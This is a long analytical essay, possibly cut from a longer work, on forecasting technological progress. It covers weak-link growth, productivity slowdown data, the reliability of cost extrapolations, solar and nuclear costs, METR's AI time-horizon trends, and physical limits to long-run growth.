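Ricón accepted that his charts could not show whether better technology was leading to economic growth. Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that many of the charts leave out cost, so a machine can improve on the chart while becoming too expensive to be worth buying. An admirer of Thiel also objected that a chart can only track a technology that exists. If inventors had stopped producing new kinds of machine in 1970, the old kinds could all have kept improving and Ricón's charts would have looked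 much the same. Ricón conceded that he had not dealt with entirely new inventions.

The British historian David Edgerton objects to the way most people date technological change. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and neglect what people use. The German army, for example, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses as well as its famous tanks. An invention usually has its largest effect decades after it appears, and some old devices spread faster than new ones.

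Edgerton's point weakens Kurzweil's timelines, which consist largely of first appearances. It also limits Gordon's conclusion to the countries that got the great inventions early. About seven in ten people in the world had electricity in 1990, and about nine in ten by the early 2020s. For a family in rural India or Bangladesh, the transformation Gordon describes may have come after 1990, during what he considers the slow period.

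### How fast progress can produce slow growth

Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of travel and 50 minutes of handling messages. Travel improves by 2% a year and messaging by 30%, and each job always needs the same amount of both.

| Year | Travel (minutes) | Messages (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Improvement rate of the whole job over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 14.3% |
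| 5 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 58.8 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 41.0 | 3.6 | 44.6 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 33.6 | 0.3 | 33.9 | 2.2% |
| 40 | 22.6 | 0.001 | 22.6 | 2.0% |

Neither technology slows down, yet the improvement rate of the whole job falls from 14% to about 2%. In the first twenty years, better messaging saves almost 50 minutes and better travel saves 16. In the next twenty, messaging can save only another 16 seconds, while travel saves 11 minutes. The growth constant of the whole job is

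k = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the remaining time that go on travel and messages, and k₁ and k₂ are their own growth constants. As messaging gets faster its share shrinks, so its rate counts for less.

After twenty years, an engineer who gives each technology equal weight could truthfully report that messaging was improving as fast as ever, while an economist who weights them by time could report that the job as a whole was hardly getting faster. Weighting also affects published averages. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* reports an average predicted rate of 19% a year for the more than 1,700 domains that Singh and colleagues studied. That average gives a narrow class of software the same weight as a major branch of engineering, so it is consistent with economic growth of 2%.

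The economist William Baumol used wages and prices to describe a similar effect in the 1960s, now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still takes four players about as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. Suppose that factory workers meanwhile become twice as productive and their pay doubles. Orchestras have to raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians will eventually take other jobs. A concert then costs twice as much relative to factory goods. If people keep buying concerts, schooling and nursing in the same proportion to factory goods, a growing share of spending and work goes to these slowly improving activities, and growth in the whole economy slows towards their rate.

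Specialisation also makes it harder for any one advance to raise overall productivity. A reader of Ricón's post estimated that grain growing made up 36% of an eighteenth-century economy, so a 5% improvement in grain growing would have raised overall productivity by 1.8%. Health care is one of the largest modern industries, but if it makes up 10% of the economy, the same improvement would add only 0.5%.

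Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the idea a more general form, which they call weak links. Total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one task can replace another. When σ is 0.5, the formula for two tasks with speeds Y₁ and Y₂ is 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂), which is the job in the table. Whenever σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. When σ is above 1, people can replace the slow task with the fast one, and the fast one eventually determines the overall speed.

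The prediction of slow growth therefore depends on whether the job requires the trip. If a video call can replace it, the 34 minutes shrink to well under one minute. Calls have replaced some trips, but people travelled farther each year during the decades when telephone calls became cheap, so on the whole messages have not replaced travel.

Replacement has been more important in production. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had improved as they did, total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and equipment) would have grown 87% less from 1950 to 2023. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more of the tasks that had been improving slowly. The 87% is a rough figure. Jones and Tonetti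 warn that the numbers in their March 2026 draft may change, and they used an AI tool to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year.

Weak links can also produce bursts of growth. Supply Side Liberal suggests that steady improvement in a narrow domain hardly affects the economy until the new technology overtakes the one in use, after which people switch quickly. For example, a technology that costs ten times as much as its rival and gets 10% better each year needs about 24 years to catch up. For most of that time almost nobody buys it, so it adds almost nothing to national productivity. Then adoption rises steeply along an S-curve and economists record a boom, although the technology is still improving at the same rate.

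### What productivity statistics show

The standard measure is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, a review that appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024, compared its growth in five countries before and after 2005:

| | Growth per year, 1996–2005 | Growth per year, 2006–2017 |
|---|---|---|
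| France | 1.65% | 0.66% |
| Germany | 1.85% | 0.91% |
| Japan | 1.68% | 0.85% |
| United Kingdom | 2.21% | 0.45% |
| United States | 2.62% | 1.00% |

The dates for Japan and the United States differ slightly. If the earlier American trend had continued, income per person in 2017 would have been about $12,600 higher. The drop looks large partly because American growth was unusually strong around 2000. But Goldin and colleagues note that growth in all five countries was broadly lower than at any time in the twentieth century.

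The statistics miss a lot of modern progress, as many people suspect. A free map on a phone and a lower risk of dying on a flight add little to measured output. Mokyr has argued that economists designed these measures for an economy of steel and wheat. But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the error has grown. Gordon points out that the statistics also missed much of the benefit of clean water and antibiotics, so earlier progress may also have been faster than it looks. Goldin and colleagues estimate that mismeasurement accounts for 0.21 of the 1.61 percentage points of the American slowdown.

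Much of the rest has little to do with invention. Slower growth in equipment and other capital per worker accounts for 44% of the American decline, and weaker growth in trade for perhaps 13%. Goldin and colleagues also examined whether work had moved into industries with slow productivity growth, as Baumol's argument would suggest. Such shifts explained very little of the decline outside Germany, because growth fell within most industries. The economist Nordhaus had found that they reduced American growth by about half a percentage point a year over the second half of the twentieth century. The cost disease may therefore slow growth steadily without being the reason it dropped after 2005.

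Goldin and colleagues consider it plausible that innovation has sped up while productivity growth has slowed, because large parts of the economy lag behind. They may be right, but this explanation makes acceleration hard to disprove, since poor growth figures could always be put down to a longer lag. A forecaster who relies on it should give a date by which the productivity gains will appear.

### Whether AI has changed the figures

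Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has bet Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth slightly above that threshold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth within the third quarter was 3.6% at an annual rate but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary widely, and even 2.1% is well below the roughly 3% growth of the late 1990s and early 2000s boom reported by Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*.

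AI has not yet clearly changed national productivity figures. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, conclude that its effect on total productivity is small so far and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Frey adds that productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines were working, rose only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

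The clearest sign of a change is in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. But the sector makes up only around 5% of American output, so a rise of six percentage points in its productivity growth would raise the national rate by about 0.3 points, which is hard to distinguish from normal quarterly variation.

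Optimists expect a J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on a new technology and reorganise around it, and the gains appear later. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute in February over whether the gains had begun. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors. Weak figures a few years after ChatGPT's release are therefore poor evidence that AI will disappoint, though they do count against predictions of an immediate boom.

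Forecasts of AI's effect differ mainly over how long the weak links will last. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), Cowen expects AI to add only half a percentage point to yearly American growth, because about half the economy, including government, universities and health care, resists change. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but think it reasonable to expect growth of 4–5% a year for the next 10 to 15 years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10–15%. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by 2040. This is higher than the 13% in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider because it assumes that automation will come sooner.

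Past growth supports the lower numbers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. But for most of that time, computers could take over only some of the tasks in each job, and people had to do the rest at their own pace. If AI and robots can eventually do nearly all of the remaining tasks, slow human work will no longer hold the economy back, and the record since 1970 will be a poor guide to future growth.

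## How far ahead can a past rate of improvement be trusted?

For most manufactured products, a past rate of improvement has been a usable guide to the next ten to twenty years, and forecasters can estimate its likely error in advance. Over fifty years, the likely error in forecast cost grows to a factor of about four for a slowly improving technology and several hundred for a rapidly improving one, and there is very little data for checking forecasts that long. These estimates also assume that the technology's rate of improvement doesn't change permanently. The rate for airliners did after 1958, and the rate for AI seems to have done so around 2024.

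### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond model a product's cost as a random walk with drift, and so treat each year's shock as permanent. Most earlier researchers fitted a straight line to the whole record and treated departures from it as temporary. If a shortage pushes a price 30% above that line, a forecaster using the line expects the price to return to it, while one using the random walk expects the usual percentage falls to continue from the new price.

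The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future. Solar modules were an exception for a while. A shortage of purified silicon kept their price up in the mid-2000s, and then the price fell back towards its old trend.

A forecaster who uses the random walk estimates the average step from m yearly changes in cost and projects it τ years ahead. Let s be the typical size of a yearly shock and E the error in the logarithm of the forecast cost. The average squared error, in units of yearly noise, is

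(E/s)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from the shocks that will arrive between now and the forecast date. Because the shocks are independent, they partly cancel, so ten years of them typically add up to about 3.2 (√10) times one year's shock. This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average step exactly.

The τ²/m term comes from not knowing that step. The forecaster has only m noisy years to estimate it from, and a mistake in it repeats every year, so this part of the error doesn't cancel. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the step adds more to the error. The fraction in front corrects for estimating s from the same few years. It is 1.12 for twenty yearly changes and 2 for five.

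Faster technologies also have noisier costs. If k is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost, Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is s = 0.02 + 0.76k. With m = 20, this gives:

| | k = 0.10 | k = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost | 9.5% | 39% |
| Yearly noise, s | 0.096 | 0.40 |
| Forecast fall over 10 years | 2.7-fold | 148-fold |
| Typical error after 10 years | factor of 1.5 | factor of 5 |
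| Forecast fall over 50 years | 148-fold | 72 billion-fold |
| Typical error after 50 years | factor of 3.8 | factor of 270 |

The slow technology's forecast is more reliable for predicting what a product will cost in 2076, but both forecasts are about equally reliable for predicting when the cost will fall below a given level. An error of a factor of 270 is about eleven years of progress for the fast technology, and an error of a factor of 3.8 is about thirteen years for the slow one.

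Farmer and Lafond found that shocks come in runs, with one good year tending to follow another, so the typical errors in the table are too small. They added a term that carries part of each year's shock into the next, and a carry-over of 63% matched the errors they observed. With that value, the typical errors rise to factors of 1.7 and 9 after ten years, and 6 and about 2,000 after fifty.

### Thousands of forecasts from the past

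Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting: they applied it at past dates and compared its forecasts with what followed. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. At each past date, they used only the five most recent yearly changes to forecast the cost for every later year in the record. This gave 6,391 forecasts for up to twenty years ahead.

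The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. This is better evidence for the formula than their overall size, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% carry-over to match that size. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost records, they got only about 25%, which predicts errors that are too small. They acknowledge that the true value probably differs between technologies and that most of the records are too short to measure it.

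They also found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the sixteen years they tested. If rates drifted quickly, old data would have made the forecasts worse. But they found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years.

The sample of 53 technologies is less broad than its size suggests, because 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals and none is measured by the speed of a vehicle or the capacity of a communication link. The evidence is also much thinner at long horizons. Judging by the lengths of the records, only nine technologies could provide a forecast twenty years ahead, and 54 of the 121 such forecasts concern the cost of American milk. Farmer and Lafond found that the results changed little when they gave each technology equal weight or dropped half of them at random. Still, a fifty-year forecast for a fast-improving technology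 relies on a formula that nobody has tested on such a case.

The choice of the 53 technologies also favors the method. Farmer and Lafond dropped thirteen others, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, because they had not clearly improved over their whole record. A forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which ones to drop. The results therefore show how well one can forecast a technology that keeps improving, but not how often an improving technology stops improving.

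### Coal, nuclear power and solar cells

In the 1950s, the three main candidates for cheap electricity were coal, solar and nuclear power, and their costs have since diverged widely. The price of coal stayed roughly flat, while solar modules became far cheaper. Nuclear power was as new as solar when the first commercial plant opened in 1956, but Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of its electricity has generally risen two- or threefold. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

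Comparing the technologies alone leaves out part of the cost of electricity. A solar plant also needs land, wiring and installation, which have become cheaper more slowly than modules, and its owner may have to pay for storage. A coal plant's construction cost fell until about 1980 and then rose. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, and typical plants turn a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Doubling that share would only halve the fuel bill, whereas the cost of solar modules has halved about every seven years.

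Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of solar module prices that we can now partly check. They started from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and assumed that prices would keep falling about 10% a year. In 2013 dollars, their method gives a central forecast of about $0.27 per watt for 2024 and $0.15 for 2030. The 95% range for 2030 runs from about $0.02 to $1.20, and they gave a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

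By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling standard modules for about $0.10 a watt, or between 7 and 8 cents in 2013 dollars, and prices stayed near that level in 2025. The price had already fallen to half the central forecast for 2030. It was just inside the 95% range for 2024, which starts at about 6 cents. Part of the fall came from a glut that had many manufacturers selling at a loss. American buyers paid two or three times as much, largely because of tariffs. Prices fell as forecast, but faster than the central estimate, so the wide range was justified.

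The same method gives the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose price had no trend. If solar's price falls 10% a year, the central forecasts cross after eleven years, in 2024, but solar has only an even chance of being cheaper by then. Even if the rival's price never moved, the chance that solar would be cheaper by 2030 would be just 72%. The date of overtaking is therefore uncertain by many years, despite a large and well-documented difference in rates.

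They had less success predicting how much solar power people would use. A simple extrapolation of its growth suggested that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, whereas an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario had solar panels generating 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. The agency's figure now looks too low. Because adoption levels off, a technology's early rate of spread is a poor guide to its later spread, even when its price follows a steady trend.

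### Production data and expert opinion

Information about a technology's production should improve the forecast. Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas on their 62 technologies, and *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. They also found that the square root of the error, measured in logarithms, grew by about 0.025 for each year of horizon, so each extra year adds more to the error than the last. The long-run outlook is slightly better under Farmer and Lafond's formula, in which the typical error eventually grows in proportion to the horizon.

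The small difference between the two laws is expected from Sahal's identity, because production usually grows exponentially. Lafond and colleagues later extended the random-walk method to experience curves and tested it on 51 products and technologies. It worked reasonably well, but they assumed that the forecaster already knew future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and a forecaster expects production to grow by 30% a year when it actually grows by 20%. After twenty years, the cost forecast will be too low by a factor of about 1.7, even if the experience curve is exactly right.

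Experience curves are still the better tool when a government is deciding how much to buy, because a trend over time can't show what difference the purchases would make. If the aim is only to predict a future cost, production data add little unless the forecaster has good information about orders.

On the available evidence, simple formulas forecast technology costs better than experts do, even though experts have detailed knowledge that cost records lack. In 2021 Jing Meng and three colleagues compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts made by applying Wright's law and Moore's law to data from before each forecast date. They checked both against costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' central forecasts were closer.

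Both groups underestimated progress in almost every case. Farmer and Lafond's long-horizon forecasts tended to overestimate it, probably because the samples differed. Many of the energy technologies had government support that grew greatly in the 2000s and 2010s, while most of the chemicals had none. Neither bias can safely be used to correct a forecast for a new technology. Experts may do better than a formula when there are no past data to extrapolate, as with a technology that has only just been invented.

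### Sudden jumps

A forecast from past data can fail because progress leaps ahead in a single step. AI Impacts searched for such discontinuities to judge how likely one is in AI. The search started from about ninety suggested inventions, according to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its previous rate, and another five by between ten and a hundred years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) counts 53 events besides the ten that were smaller or less certain, but does not separate the five from the rest.

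Five of the ten largest concern ships, aircraft, missiles or telegraphs: the two Atlantic cables of 1858 and 1866, the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 for its size, the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, and the first intercontinental missile for the speed at which it could carry a weapon across the ocean.

These counts don't show how often a forecaster should expect a jump. AI Impacts cautions that it did not choose its trends at random, but looked for places where a jump seemed likely. It also measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which favours slow trends. If a measure grows exponentially with constant k, a jump by a factor J equals ln(J)/k years of progress. A fourfold jump equals 69 years at k = 0.02 but only four years at k = 0.35. To gain a century at once, a technology must improve about sevenfold at the slower rate and more than a quadrillionfold at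 the faster one. A technology like the computer chip could therefore advance very abruptly without appearing on the list.

Anyone who had treated the *Great Eastern* or the 1919 flight as the start of a faster trend would have been wrong for decades. The *Great Eastern* was so much larger than other ships that nobody built a bigger one for about forty years. It lost money carrying passengers, but it was the only ship that could hold the whole 1866 cable, so one discontinuity helped to produce another. The 1919 flight took about sixteen hours, when the fastest liners needed more than four days, but regular passenger flights across the Atlantic began only in 1939.

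Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extreme shocks in their cost data. The two results are compatible because Farmer and Lafond mostly tracked the costs of individual products, which change as factories improve, while AI Impacts often tracked a function, such as crossing the Atlantic, where a new kind of machine can suddenly replace an old one. The longer a forecast extends, the more likely such a replacement becomes, and the less a single product's record can reveal about it.

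### Changes of pace

A lasting change in the rate of improvement causes a larger error in a long forecast than a one-time jump does, because its effect keeps growing. If the rate k changes by Δk just after someone makes a forecast, the forecast will be off by a factor of exp(Δk × τ) after τ years. A forecaster in 1958 who expected airliners to go on getting 5% faster each year would have been too high by a factor of 1.6 in 1968, which might have been put down to chance, and by a factor of 28 in 2026.

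Such a change can take a long time to notice. Suppose that a product with yearly noise of 0.096 slows from k = 0.10 to k = 0.05. After n years, the logarithm of its cost has fallen 0.05n less than the old trend implied, while random shocks typically move it by 0.096√n. The shortfall reaches twice the typical noise only after about fifteen years. If the shocks carry over from year to year as much as Farmer and Lafond's best match implies, it takes about 28 years. Speed records and scheduled flight times contain much less random variation than costs, so changes in them are easier to see.

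Hindcasts include the changes of pace in the historical records, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. That is reassuring for forecasts of ten or twenty years, but over a century, even a technology that changes pace once in forty years will probably do so at least once.

### AI as a test in progress

AI has one of the fastest measured trends of any technology, and its rate appears to have changed recently. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success as the tasks get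 longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them much sooner than a person would.

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it changed the tasks and recalculated the rate. The doubling times below are from METR (2026). The last column shows what each would mean for a model that starts with a 27-hour horizon.

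| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 360 hours |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 580 hours |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1,300 hours |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold | 2,800 hours |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold | 8,200 hours |

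A two-year forecast ranges from about nine weeks of human work to about four years, depending on the period and tasks chosen. Some of the difference is unrelated to progress in AI. Revising the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those for newer models rose. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

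In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, much shorter than the original estimate of seven months. But it is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023, so it isn't clear that progress has sped up again since then.

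Ajeya Cotra of METR found it hard to forecast even one year of this trend. In January 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued, and gave a range of about 15 to 40. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

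In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to Cotra's original forecast. The comparison may be unfair to her later view, because METR used new, harder tasks after warning that its old ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, one year of growth gives 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours with 131 days and 93 hours with 89 days. The reported 27 hours is towards the lower end of this range, but the change of tasks makes it impossible to say which rate was most accurate.

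### What the AI trend measures

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down, but its slope, which gives the doubling time, stays the same. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

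Each tenfold increase in task length may also add a different amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

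The easy stretch could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, because AI crossed it between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes on METR's revised tasks, and February 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour. It doesn't explain the growth from there to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling every 113 days. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with length in that range.

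A trend on well-defined test tasks may not apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

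The size of the gap is uncertain. If a fifth of the tasks people give AI are impossible as stated, no model can reach an 80% success rate at any task length, and Naam discusses an objection of this kind. He also relied on estimates that convert scores on a different index into METR's units. But a forecaster would extrapolate the growth rate, and over several years a slower rate in real work would matter more than a lower starting point.

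### If the rate keeps changing

A forecaster needs to know why the trend in AI ability sped up before extending it. Epoch AI, a research group, finds a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train such models partly by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers can be checked. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

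*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly raising the share of computing power they spend on this kind of training. That share can double several times while it is small, but once it is large, the computing power spent on this training can grow only as fast as the total. The horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The post gave the same rate for the period since 2024, so the slowdown has not clearly arrived.

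Progress could also accelerate as AI takes over AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded on 5 November that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This evidence comes mainly from one company, Anthropic, and covers roughly a year.

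Small changes in the doubling time soon dominate a forecast. The table starts at 3.6 months and compares a constant doubling time with one that shrinks or grows by 10% at each doubling:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 14-fold | 1,400-fold | infinite |
| Constant doubling time | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 8-fold | 41-fold | 155-fold |

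The formula reaches infinity because its shrinking intervals add up to only 36 months. Like Stine's curve for the speed of travel, it must fail before that point, and it does not show what would happen instead. METR found in March 2025 that a constant doubling time fitted its data much better than a curve of this kind, but the fastest progress came later.

Farmer and Lafond's error formula can't show which row is right, because a doubling time of 3.6 months means a k of 2.3, well above the 0.84 of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in their sample. New measurements will also take time to help. After one year the three paths differ by less than a factor of two, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone ran from 5 to 66 hours.

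## What can recent rates tell us about the next few centuries?

If we know how fast a technology is improving and what its physical limit is, we can calculate the latest date at which the trend can end. Most trends will probably end sooner. A forecast over several centuries depends less on today's exact rate than on where the limit is and how often the rate changes, and past data are poor evidence about both.

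### The speed of light as a deadline

The jets of 1958 flew at about 250 metres per second. Light travels 1.2 million times as fast. If jets had improved at the rate Lienhard fitted to aircraft records, tenfold every thirty years, they would have reached the speed of light after

30 × log₁₀(1,200,000) ≈ 182 years,

or in about 2140. A slower rate only postpones the date. At 5% a year it takes 287 years, and at 1% about 1,400.

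Energy would become a problem sooner. If jet speeds rose tenfold every thirty years, they would reach a tenth of the speed of light around 2110. Accelerating 100 tonnes, less than the take-off weight of many airliners, to that speed would take at least as much energy as the world now uses in 26 days.

The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a more optimistic chart by George Whitesides, then head of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. He noted that top speeds had stalled, but said vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold gains resumed. He spoke in 2011, so speed would have had to rise tenfold every eleven years from Apollo 10's record to meet that date. The Technium bet against vehicles reaching the speed of light this century.

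These limits are a poor guide to when progress will stop. In 1958 the speed of light allowed another 182 years of growth at Lienhard's rate, and the half-orbit floor on travel time allowed about 44, but airliner speeds stopped rising almost immediately.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

A measure on a logistic curve has a growth constant of

k × (1 − Q/L)

where Q is its present level and L is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling it grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential, so 10% growth becomes 9.9%. Costs that improve at this pace typically vary by about 10% a year for other reasons, judging by Farmer and Lafond's data, which is a hundred times the gap.

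The gap widens, but the random shocks accumulate too. This table follows a measure with k = 0.10 and that much noise, starting from 1% of its ceiling:

| Share of ceiling reached | Years since 1% | Growth constant | Shortfall from an exponential | Typical drift from shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 0.090 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.6 |
| 25% | 35 | 0.075 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.8 |
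| 50% | 46 | 0.050 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.9 |
| 75% | 57 | 0.025 | factor of 4.0 | factor of 2.1 |

Even halfway to the ceiling, after 46 years, the shortfall is no larger than chance would often produce.

If the data don't show a ceiling, a forecaster has to guess it, and the guess affects the final level much more than the date when growth levels off. A ceiling ten times higher delays levelling off by only 3.3 doublings, which is less than seven years for a technology that doubles every two years but a century for one that doubles every thirty. The logistic curve that Magee fitted to Moore's early data put the ceiling too low by a factor of at least 100,000, but a technology that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 100,000 in only 33 years.

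Platt used the same reasoning for population in 1965. If the population doubled every forty years, it would reach 50 billion by 2120, close to the most he thought the Earth could feed even at starvation level. Doubling the food supply would delay that limit by only forty years. He was right that growth had to slow, and his figure of 6 billion for 2000 was very close. But growth was already slowing by 2000 because people were having fewer children. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at around 10 billion in the 2080s, far below the limit he estimated.

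### Growth for ten thousand years

The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

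The exact number of atoms hardly matters. If people could reach only 1% of the galaxy, the limit would arrive about 230 years sooner. Expanding through space doesn't keep up with exponential growth. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at the speed of light, its total resources t years after setting out are proportional to t³. They grow at a rate of 3/t, which drops below 2% a year after 150 years.

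Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. But the Earth absorbs only about 6,000 times as much power from the Sun as humanity uses, and energy use growing at that rate would match it in roughly 380 years. Nuclear power wouldn't allow much more growth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. After 300 years of such growth, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 10°C.

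The main objection is that economic growth needn't use more matter or energy. People may value a better medicine or film more without it containing more atoms, and there are vastly more ways to arrange atoms than there are atoms. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, answers with a deliberately absurd case in which the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and the galaxy holds one person for every atom, each enjoying a whole year of such seconds. An economy growing at 2% a year would pass even that level in a little over 9,100 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still.

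This argument makes ten thousand years of 2% growth very hard to believe, though Karnofsky says it isn't a proof. It also assumes that growth means a real gain in whatever people value. But official statistics link price comparisons between neighbouring years, and it isn't clear that they measure any fixed quantity over thousands of years.

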